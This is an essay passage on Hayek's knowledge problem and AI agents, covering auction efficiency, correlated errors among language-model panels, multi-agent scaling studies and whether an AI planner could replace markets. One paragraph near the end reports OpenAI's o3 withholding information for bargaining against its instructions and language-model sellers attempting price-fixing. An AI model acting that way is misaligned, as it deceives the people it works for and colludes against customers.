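A working-paper version of *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* compares this auction with a price fixed in advance. With a fixed price, the loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*m*. If values and costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a fixed price of 1/2 wastes 25% of the gains with one trader on each side, about 13% with ten and 5% with 100. The number of willing buyers rarely equals the number of willing sellers at that price, so some of them can't trade. This supports Hayek's case against a planning board that has only statistics. Such a board could work out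 that 1/2 is the best price on average, but the auction also responds to the values and costs of the traders who actually turn up.

The theorem assumes that each trader's value or cost is private and independent of everyone else's. It also assumes that traders know how likely the various values and costs are, and that each makes the best offer given how the others behave. *Price Discovery* (Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis, 2018) extends the analysis to values that tend to rise and fall together, and to goods whose worth to one trader depends partly on what others know. In those cases, there may be no equilibrium in which all buyers follow one rule and all sellers follow another.

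Language-model traders often violate the last assumption, that everyone chooses offers well. In the rebuilt version of Smith's market, with 11 traders on each side, GPT-5.4 traders lost almost half of the surplus. The theorem suggests a loss of well under 1% at that size, though it doesn't strictly apply because the market had different rules. Adding more traders wouldn't help if they all held out for one more cent until time ran out.

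### Many copies, one mistake

Developers can add agents much more easily than an economy can add people. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss large collectives of agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, meaning systems more capable than large organisations of people. They calculate that if recent trends in computing continued for a decade, developers could run more than eight billion copies of an agent for every one they can run today.

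How much those copies add depends on what each one knows. Copies that trade for different owners each bring a value or cost that the others don't have, but a second copy that answers the same question from the same information may add almost nothing.

Suppose *N* agents estimate the number of coins in a jar. Their estimates are right on average, each has the same variance σ² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two agents have correlation *r*. The variance of the group's average estimate is

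σ² × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*]

We can think of each error as having a shared part and a private part. The private parts tend to cancel out as the group grows, but the shared part remains. The table gives the variance of the average as a multiple of one agent's variance.

| Correlation between errors | 3 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
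| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.50 |

With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents reduce the variance to 0.55, and no number of agents can reduce it below 0.5. In general, *N* agents with correlation *r* do as well as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent agents. At a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are therefore equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to just under two.

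Voting has a similar limit. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same formula for the share of agents that answer correctly. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates how often a majority is wrong when a common influence affects every voter. If each voter is right 70% of the time and the correlation between the influences on any two voters is 0.5, the majority would be right only about 77% of the time even with an unlimited number of voters. If the voters were independent, the majority's accuracy would approach 100% as more were added.

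### How alike are the models' mistakes?

Models from different developers still often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even after accounting for shared developers. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, since accurate models that all gave the right answer to a wrongly marked question would appear to share an error.

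Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched what most of 100 people had said. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the panel would have been right about 94% of the time if the models' errors had been independent.

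On two similar sets of questions, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member. Identifying that member in advance requires knowing the correct answers, so a panel can still be a sensible choice when nobody knows them. Making the models reason step by step didn't help and raised the correlation to 0.46.

Ten human votes were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on these questions. This comparison favours people, because the answer most of them gave was counted as correct. If all nine models interpreted an ambiguous sentence in a reasonable way that most people didn't, Kohli's method would record nine related errors.

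More recent models seem to be even more alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses to a prompt. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, so these models, from three different developers, were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models, each with two different prompts, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

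A low correlation doesn't make a panel accurate, however. On the 400 comparisons that all the models judged, the three leading models got 93% right by majority vote, and the ten weaker judges got 60%. The leading models tended to make the same errors, but this matters less because they made few.

A group of models can choose the wrong answer even when one of them has given the right one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. This resembles Hayek's problem, since the knowledge exists in the group but neither voting nor using the best single model always finds it. A market might do better than a vote because confident agents can stake more money, but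 only if the agents that are right are also more confident.

### Do different agents beat the best agents?

If shared mistakes are the problem, a varied group might outperform a group of the best individuals, as Hong and Page (2004) argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their simulation, agents search for the highest point on a circle of positions with random heights. Each agent has a short list of step sizes. An agent with steps of 2, 7 and 11 checks the positions that far ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher one, and stops when none of them is higher. Another agent in the group then continues from there. The agents that do best alone tend to have similar lists, so they get stuck in the same places. Randomly chosen groups reached higher points on average than groups of these top agents.

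Hong and Page also proved that a random team can outperform a team of the best individual agents. Their theorem assumes that one agent does better alone than any other, that even this agent sometimes gets stuck, and that wherever one agent gets stuck short of the best solution, another can find an improvement. A large enough pool contains many copies of the best agent, so a team of top performers consists entirely of these copies and gets stuck wherever one of them would. A large enough random team almost certainly includes, for each of these sticking points, an agent who can find an improvement, so it reaches the best solution.

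The mathematician Abigail Thompson called these arguments "fundamentally flawed" in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She objected that the theorem has little to do with diversity or ability in the usual sense. It compares many copies of one agent, which add nothing to each other, with a team whose success follows almost directly from the assumptions. This is a serious objection to using the theorem to decide whom a university should hire, because the ten best applicants are not copies of one another.

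This objection has less force for artificial agents, because a developer who runs ten copies of her best model has set up almost exactly the comparison in the theorem. The copies can still differ somewhat, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. But the theorem also assumes that everyone can recognise an improvement, which gets less attention and may not hold for artificial agents. Hong and Page's agents can see which of two positions is higher, while the 15 models that answered questions about Colombian law had no such test. Diversity is therefore more promising for writing software, where agents can run a program to see whether it works, than for legal questions they can't check.

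Later simulations showed that the result also depends on the landscape. Groups of the best performers outperform diverse groups when neighbouring positions have similar heights, because skill at finding high ground in one place then carries over to another. Giving agents a larger range of possible step sizes can reverse this. After replicating the original models, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

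Evidence from language models is also mixed. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. This panel of 11 got 91.5% of general questions right, slightly less than the 93.3% for a panel of three made up of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On safety questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the panel of 11 got 71.3% right, compared with 68.0% for the panel of three. These gaps amount to about seven questions out of 400 and ten out of 300, so neither is decisive.

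### One agent or several on the same budget?

Groups may still be useful for dividing up work, even if their members think alike. *Economy of Minds* tested this but gave the single agent less computation than the group. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to equalise the computation budgets. They tested nine models on six kinds of task, with one agent and with four ways of organising several. The table shows average success rates for one agent and two of the group arrangements. In the first, agents work separately and the system simply joins their results. In the second, a coordinator assigns and checks the work.

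| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Running commands on a computer | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Only financial analysis improved greatly. One agent could read news about regulation while others studied company filings or business operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and made the item. The group instead assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check supplies that everyone could already see, so it used much of its budget discussing a job with only a few steps.

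A third arrangement, in which agents debated one another, did slightly better than a single agent at web research (35%) and office tasks (66%). Averaged over all tasks and arrangements, groups did 0.3% worse than a single agent, which is practically no difference.

The budgets may not have been as equal as intended. Kim, Gu and colleagues report that they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, but also that a coordinated group had about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as a single agent, with nearly the same overall success rate. By that count, the group must have used about three times as many tokens, perhaps because the count includes messages between agents. If the groups did use more computation, their losses in Minecraft are even more striking, while part of their gain in finance may come from the extra computation.

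According to Kim, Gu and colleagues, groups stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain and coordination still takes as much work. The table partly supports this, since all three tasks with a single-agent score above 50% got worse under both arrangements. But groups don't always help when a single agent scores low. Single agents scored below 45% on web research and computer commands, and groups did little or no better.

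The evidence for the threshold is weaker than the study suggests. With only six kinds of task, results from different models on the same task aren't fully independent evidence. When the researchers allowed for this, only the finding that models which do well alone also do well in groups held up. They describe the separate pattern, that groups help less when the single agent is good, as only suggestive under this check. Some of that pattern could also be due to chance, because each score on two of the tasks came from only 20 problems, and a model that was lucky when working alone will seem to do worse in a group.

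Most of these groups had no more than four agents, but the researchers also tried up to nine with two of Google's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier when its agents debated, and gained little beyond five when they had a coordinator. Across the main experiments, the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. If that trend continued, a group of ten would need about 157 turns for work that one agent does in seven, but the main experiments didn't include groups that large.

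Combining different models didn't change the overall result much. Among 13 mixed groups doing web research, those with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than groups made up only of the stronger model. Mixed groups that debated scored 2 points higher.

A later study, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), suggests a larger ideal size, but by a different measure. Groups of agents built web applications, and they used the fewest tokens per agent when there were about eight agents. The total number of tokens can still rise as agents are added, and tokens per agent doesn't show whether eight agents build a better application than one.

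### When a few agents do most of the work

In much larger groups, extra agents don't necessarily contribute equally. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) recorded more than 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents working on coding, planning and reasoning tasks. It traced how agents responded to each statement by revising it, disputing it, splitting off a subtask or merging it with something else. Most statements led to little further work, while a few led to very long chains of responses. A small share of the agents produced much of the work, and the work was more concentrated in larger groups.

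Venkatesh and Cui call these agents "intellectual elites", although every agent in a group ran on the same model with the same prompt and tools. They attribute the inequality to a feedback effect. Once a few agents have built on a statement, others are more likely to do the same, so small early differences grow. A large group may therefore spend most of its effort on an idea that happened to attract attention early, and something important that another agent noticed may never affect the result.

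They also found that as groups grew, agents produced more subtasks and disagreements but did not merge the results at the same rate. When the researchers made the system call for a merge after a line of work had branched too far, groups completed more tasks, especially where merging had lagged the most.

This study doesn't show how many agents a given task needs, because Venkatesh and Cui enlarged the tasks along with the groups. Some of the longer chains may reflect larger tasks. They also measured an agent's contribution by how many statements it produced, so an agent that wrote many statements of little value would count as part of the elite.

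A double auction avoids much of this difficulty because a computer can combine the offers by sorting them. With 1,000 traders instead of ten, the computer has more numbers to sort, but no trader has to read the other 999 offers. Agents that coordinate through written messages have to read and reconcile what others send, and they can run out of attention, as the contractors did when their inboxes filled with requests.

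## Could one very capable system replace the many?

A single very capable system would be a central planner of the kind Hayek opposed in 1945. It could compute better plans than any past planner and collect far more of the facts. With accurate information, it would also avoid many of the losses that groups of agents suffer, since it wouldn't have to haggle or reconcile messages from hundreds of members. But its capability wouldn't by itself give people a reason to tell it the truth.

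### The case for a planner

In the 1930s Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board find prices by trial and error. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he wrote that his answer to Hayek would now be "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the equations of supply and demand in less than a second. He saw the market as an older, slower device for the same job, and an unreliable one, because prices overshoot and may never settle.

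Lange conceded that some economies might be too complicated for any computer, and that planners would still have to check a computer's forecasts against what people bought in shops. But he thought computers could guide long-term investment in a way markets never had, because today's prices don't reflect the incomes and wants that a new industry will create.

According to APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), the Financial Times columnist Martin Sandbu asked in 2026 whether AI undermines the strongest argument against central planning by making the planner's information problem easier. *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a hostile reply by Streetwise Professor, quotes his suggestion that AI might predict what people want and can produce "better than market prices could ever summarise". Such a system would work out much of the content of the equations that somebody had to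 supply to Lange's computer.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, make a similar argument with a model of a firm, such as a café chain with a headquarters and local managers. If a manager can't pass on what she knows about her neighbourhood, it is best for her to own the café, because she then has more reason to keep learning. If AI can record her knowledge and copy it, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge. With *N* similar cafés, central ownership is sure to be better when

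*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)]

Here *λ* is how many times as valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates her café with the others, *α* is the share of its value that her effort keeps if she works without headquarters, and *K* is the number of cafés headquarters can coordinate. Suppose there are ten cafés and *α* is 0.2. If headquarters can coordinate only five of them, *λ* has to be about 2.5 for centralisation to be better. If it can coordinate all ten, 1.24 is enough. So AI favours centralisation both by making knowledge easier to copy and by raising *K*. However, the model assumes that the recorded knowledge reaches headquarters complete and accurate.

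Acemoglu (2023) thinks AI planning is only a "superficial" challenge to Hayek, partly because planners may have bad aims. He argues that Stalin had enough information during the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s and used it to extract more grain. Acemoglu is more worried that markets will stop using dispersed information if a large share of humanity relies on the same model, run by one of a few companies. He still wants decentralisation but thinks preserving it may now take regulation.

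Whether a planner could work depends on whether it can compute the best plan, whether it can gather the data, and whether the data will be truthful. People often argue about all three at once, but a more capable system helps with some much more than others.

### Computing the plan

Boboc's *Can AI fulfil the dream of central planning?* cites Lucas Engelhardt's estimate that allocating 80,000 goods among six billion people means solving 480 trillion equations. The leading supercomputers would need about 10.5 quintillion years, and machines ten billion times faster would still need a billion years.

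This estimate is much less discouraging than it looks. It is roughly the time a standard method would take if every unknown could directly affect every other. In that case, solving ten times as many equations takes a thousand times as much work. But once the planner sets 80,000 trial prices, what each person wants to buy depends on her own tastes and income, not on what strangers order. If each of the 480 trillion demands took 1,000 calculations, a machine doing a billion billion calculations per second would finish them all in about half a second.

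The machine would then have to adjust the prices and repeat the process, perhaps many times. Scarf's example shows that a badly chosen rule for adjusting prices may never lead to equilibrium, but a planner could choose another rule. Some problems would still be too hard to compute, such as allocating many items whose value depends on which ones are received together. For ordinary goods, though, computing power seems unlikely to be the main obstacle.

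*The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson, 2024) endorses a stronger claim by the economist Murray Rothbard. He argued that a firm can't put a value on a machine or a material unless an outside market trades it, so a single owner of everything would have no way to calculate. But the owner could calculate without a market if it had the data. In the eight-trader market, a planner who knew all eight values and costs could work out that one extra unit would add 6 to the surplus and that losing one would reduce it by 7. Those figures give the same price range as the competitive equilibrium.

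### Gathering the data

Davidson's main argument is that AI can't get the data, because much of what people know is tacit: they use it but can't put it into words. Some of it doesn't exist until they have to choose. He borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling, who asks what you would pay for a can of sparkling water. You might refuse to pay $1.99 at an airport with a free drinking fountain, but pay $1.49 gladly after walking five miles in the heat. You probably couldn't tell a planner beforehand what you would pay.

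In a Wall Street Journal report quoted by DBx (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines cites Hayek and describes productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately". The company argues that a centralised intelligence would have the same trouble collecting that knowledge as a central planner would.

But a system doesn't always need people to put their knowledge into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that AI can extract experts' rules of thumb from transcripts of their work, and that Walmart's headquarters may learn more from detailed sales data than a local shopkeeper knows about his customers. A system with such data might predict fairly well who buys water on a hot day. Davidson also relied on a 2023 study to argue that language models can't generalise beyond their training data. That study is now weak evidence because AI has been solving mathematical problems that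 researchers had been unable to solve for decades, as APG notes. The argument from tacit knowledge is more convincing for rare situations, which leave few records to learn from.

The argument from discovery is harder to answer. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (1978), Hayek grants that competition would be very wasteful if anyone knew all the data, but he values it because it reveals facts that nobody would otherwise find. Streetwise Professor argues against Sandbu that if AI allocates resources, the transactions it was supposed to learn from will never take place. Boettke, in *The Wisdom of the Market*, also objects that prices don't already exist for an algorithm to collect.

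This is a good argument against a planner that learns from markets and then abolishes them, but it is less convincing against one that still lets people make some choices. Lange's planners would have let people buy consumer goods in shops, and those purchases would still have revealed what people liked. Products that nobody has made yet are a bigger difficulty. APG's example is the iPhone, which consumers weren't asking for in 2006. A planner could pay for experiments too, but it would have to decide which ones to fund. In a market, an inventor turned down by one investor can try another, who may see the idea differently.

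Consulting a thousand copies of a model wouldn't replace a thousand investors, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. A planner could fund some projects that it expected to fail. That might work, but the planner would have to act against its own best estimate, which no single investor has to do under competition.

### When the many are copies

Tacit knowledge is much less of a problem when the "many" are copies of one model. A baker can't easily hand over her feel for when the dough is ready, but a developer can copy everything a model learned in training by copying its parameters. Anything a copy learns later is stored in its logs and memory files, which the developer can pool. If a thousand copies each store different information about a company's customers, that information stays dispersed only because the developer hasn't pooled it.

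Pooling is still limited by how much text a model can consider at once, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put at 200,000 to a million tokens. If each of the thousand copies had accumulated 100,000 tokens of conversations, the total would be 100 million, or a hundred times the upper figure. The developer could summarise or search the logs, but a summary has to leave things out before anyone knows which details will matter. Hayek made the same complaint about statistics. Search avoids some of this loss, provided the system searches for the right details.

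Pooled logs also can't contain facts that no copy has discovered. Mises Wire goes further and argues that when two AI agents bargain over objectives their owners have set, they discover only what was already implicit in those objectives. In one sense this is true, since the best trades in the eight-trader market were implicit in its eight numbers. But no trader had all eight, so finding those trades was still useful. The objection is stronger when the owners don't yet know what they want, because agents with fixed objectives can't find that out for them.

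### Getting the truth

If a planner asks a buyer for her value and a seller for his cost, then sets the price halfway between, both have the same reason to misreport as when they bargain. The planner may miss worthwhile trades even if it computes perfectly, because the numbers it receives are false.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to this planner as much as to a market. However intelligent the planner is, it can't secure every worthwhile trade if both sides are free to walk away and nobody subsidises them. A planner that can force people to take part isn't bound by the theorem and might secure all those trades, but some people may then end up worse off than if it had left them alone.

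A planner could also infer people's values from their behaviour instead of asking. Capability would help most here, because people could hide little from a planner that predicted them well enough. But people who know that the planner is watching have a reason to behave differently. A shopper who expects to pay more for things she buys eagerly might learn to hesitate. The same problem arises inside firms. Streetwise Professor notes that employees know a lot that their employers don't, and that accounting and pay schemes exist partly to get them to reveal it.

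Experiments suggest that AI agents can have this problem too, contrary to Davidson's earlier view that people who delegate to AI should at least avoid it because machines "are simply not opportunistic". OpenAI's o3 withheld information to use in bargaining even though its instructions were to help the group, and language-model sellers tried to fix prices when they could message each other. A developer who owns all the agents can read their logs and retrain them, which gives her more control than an employer has over staff. But if the agents work for rival owners, each owner may want hers to misreport, and a more capable agent may be better at it.

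### What the household wants

Even honest agents have to find out what their owners want. In *Markets, agency, and trust* (2026), the philosopher Brennan McDavid, Kiesling and the engineer David Chassin argue that AI agents move Hayek's knowledge problem into the relationship between a person and the agent acting for her, rather than solving it. Kiesling explains the argument in *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions*, on her blog Knowledge Problem.

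Her example is a household with an electric car, solar panels and a heat pump. Overnight, an agent buys electricity, decides when to charge the car, and adjusts the heating within limits the family has set. In the morning the car is ready, the house is comfortable and the bill is lower than it would have been. Someone then wonders exactly what the agent did and why.

Suppose electricity is cheapest between 4 and 7 a.m. and the family usually leaves at 8, so the agent waits until 4 to charge the car. This is the wrong decision if someone has to drive to the airport at 4:30 that morning. The agent can't learn about the flight from electricity data, so the family has to mention it. Other preferences are harder to mention because people discover them only from the results. They may not know how cold a bedroom they will put up with to save a dollar until they wake up in one. Kiesling therefore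 describes delegation as a loop in which people state what they want, see what happens and revise their instructions. They also have to trust the agent, since checking every decision would defeat the purpose of having one.

AI can also make the knowledge problem smaller, so it seems too strong to say that the problem only moves. In Krishnan and Imas's simulation, a platform inferred customers' preferences more accurately when a language model read the customers' own descriptions. *The Coasean Singularity?* also predicts that agents will make preferences easier to elicit. An agent with access to the family's calendar might have known about the flight. But McDavid, Kiesling and Chassin are right that a faster or cleverer trader is of little use to a family whose wishes it has misunderstood.

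Their own system, TESS, combines private knowledge with a market. Thermostats, car chargers and water heaters submit bids that reflect their owners' preferences, and the resulting price determines which devices run. A heat pump might bid 30 cents per unit of electricity when the house is cold and 10 cents when it is nearly warm enough. At a price of 20 cents, it runs only when the house is cold. The local network can operate without information about who lives in the house or why they like it warm.

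Wholesale electricity markets in the United States go further towards planning. Streetwise Professor describes how suppliers and buyers submit offers and bids for particular hours and places, and a central program uses them to compute who should generate and how much. He compares this to the market socialism that Lange wanted. The program still depends on data from participants, who may have reasons to misstate their costs or what they are willing to pay.

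### Where planning is cheaper

Firms have long planned internally without replacing markets. In the 1980s, headquarters at the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the chain's co-founder said that managers were there to carry out the plan, not to make it. But the chain still bought its supplies from other firms and had to attract customers who could buy other food instead.

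Davidson uses General Motors to argue that firms can plan only with help from outside markets. The company had built an elaborate system for sending local information to the centre, but a downturn in 1924 revealed that it had no reliable data on sales of its own cars. Its president, Alfred Sloan, then had dealers report their sales and hired a firm to supply figures on new car registrations. This shows that planners need to know what customers are doing, but Sloan learned this through better reporting, not from a new market price, and AI could make such reporting cheaper still.

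Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see early signs of centralisation in American retailing, where single-shop businesses' share of sales and employment fell from roughly half to a third between 1977 and 2007. The decline fits their argument that information technology favours larger firms. But the large chains still compete with one another and buy from independent suppliers, so it doesn't show that planning can work without markets.

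AI also makes markets cheaper to use. *The Coasean Singularity?* expects agents to cut the costs of finding trading partners and enforcing contracts, which are among the reasons firms do things internally. A café chain might use AI to run every shop from headquarters, or it might let each shop's agent choose suppliers, which headquarters used to do. The outcome depends on whether the cost of central management or the cost of using markets falls further. That is likely to differ between ordering flour, where every shop needs much the same thing, and choosing a menu for one neighbourhood.
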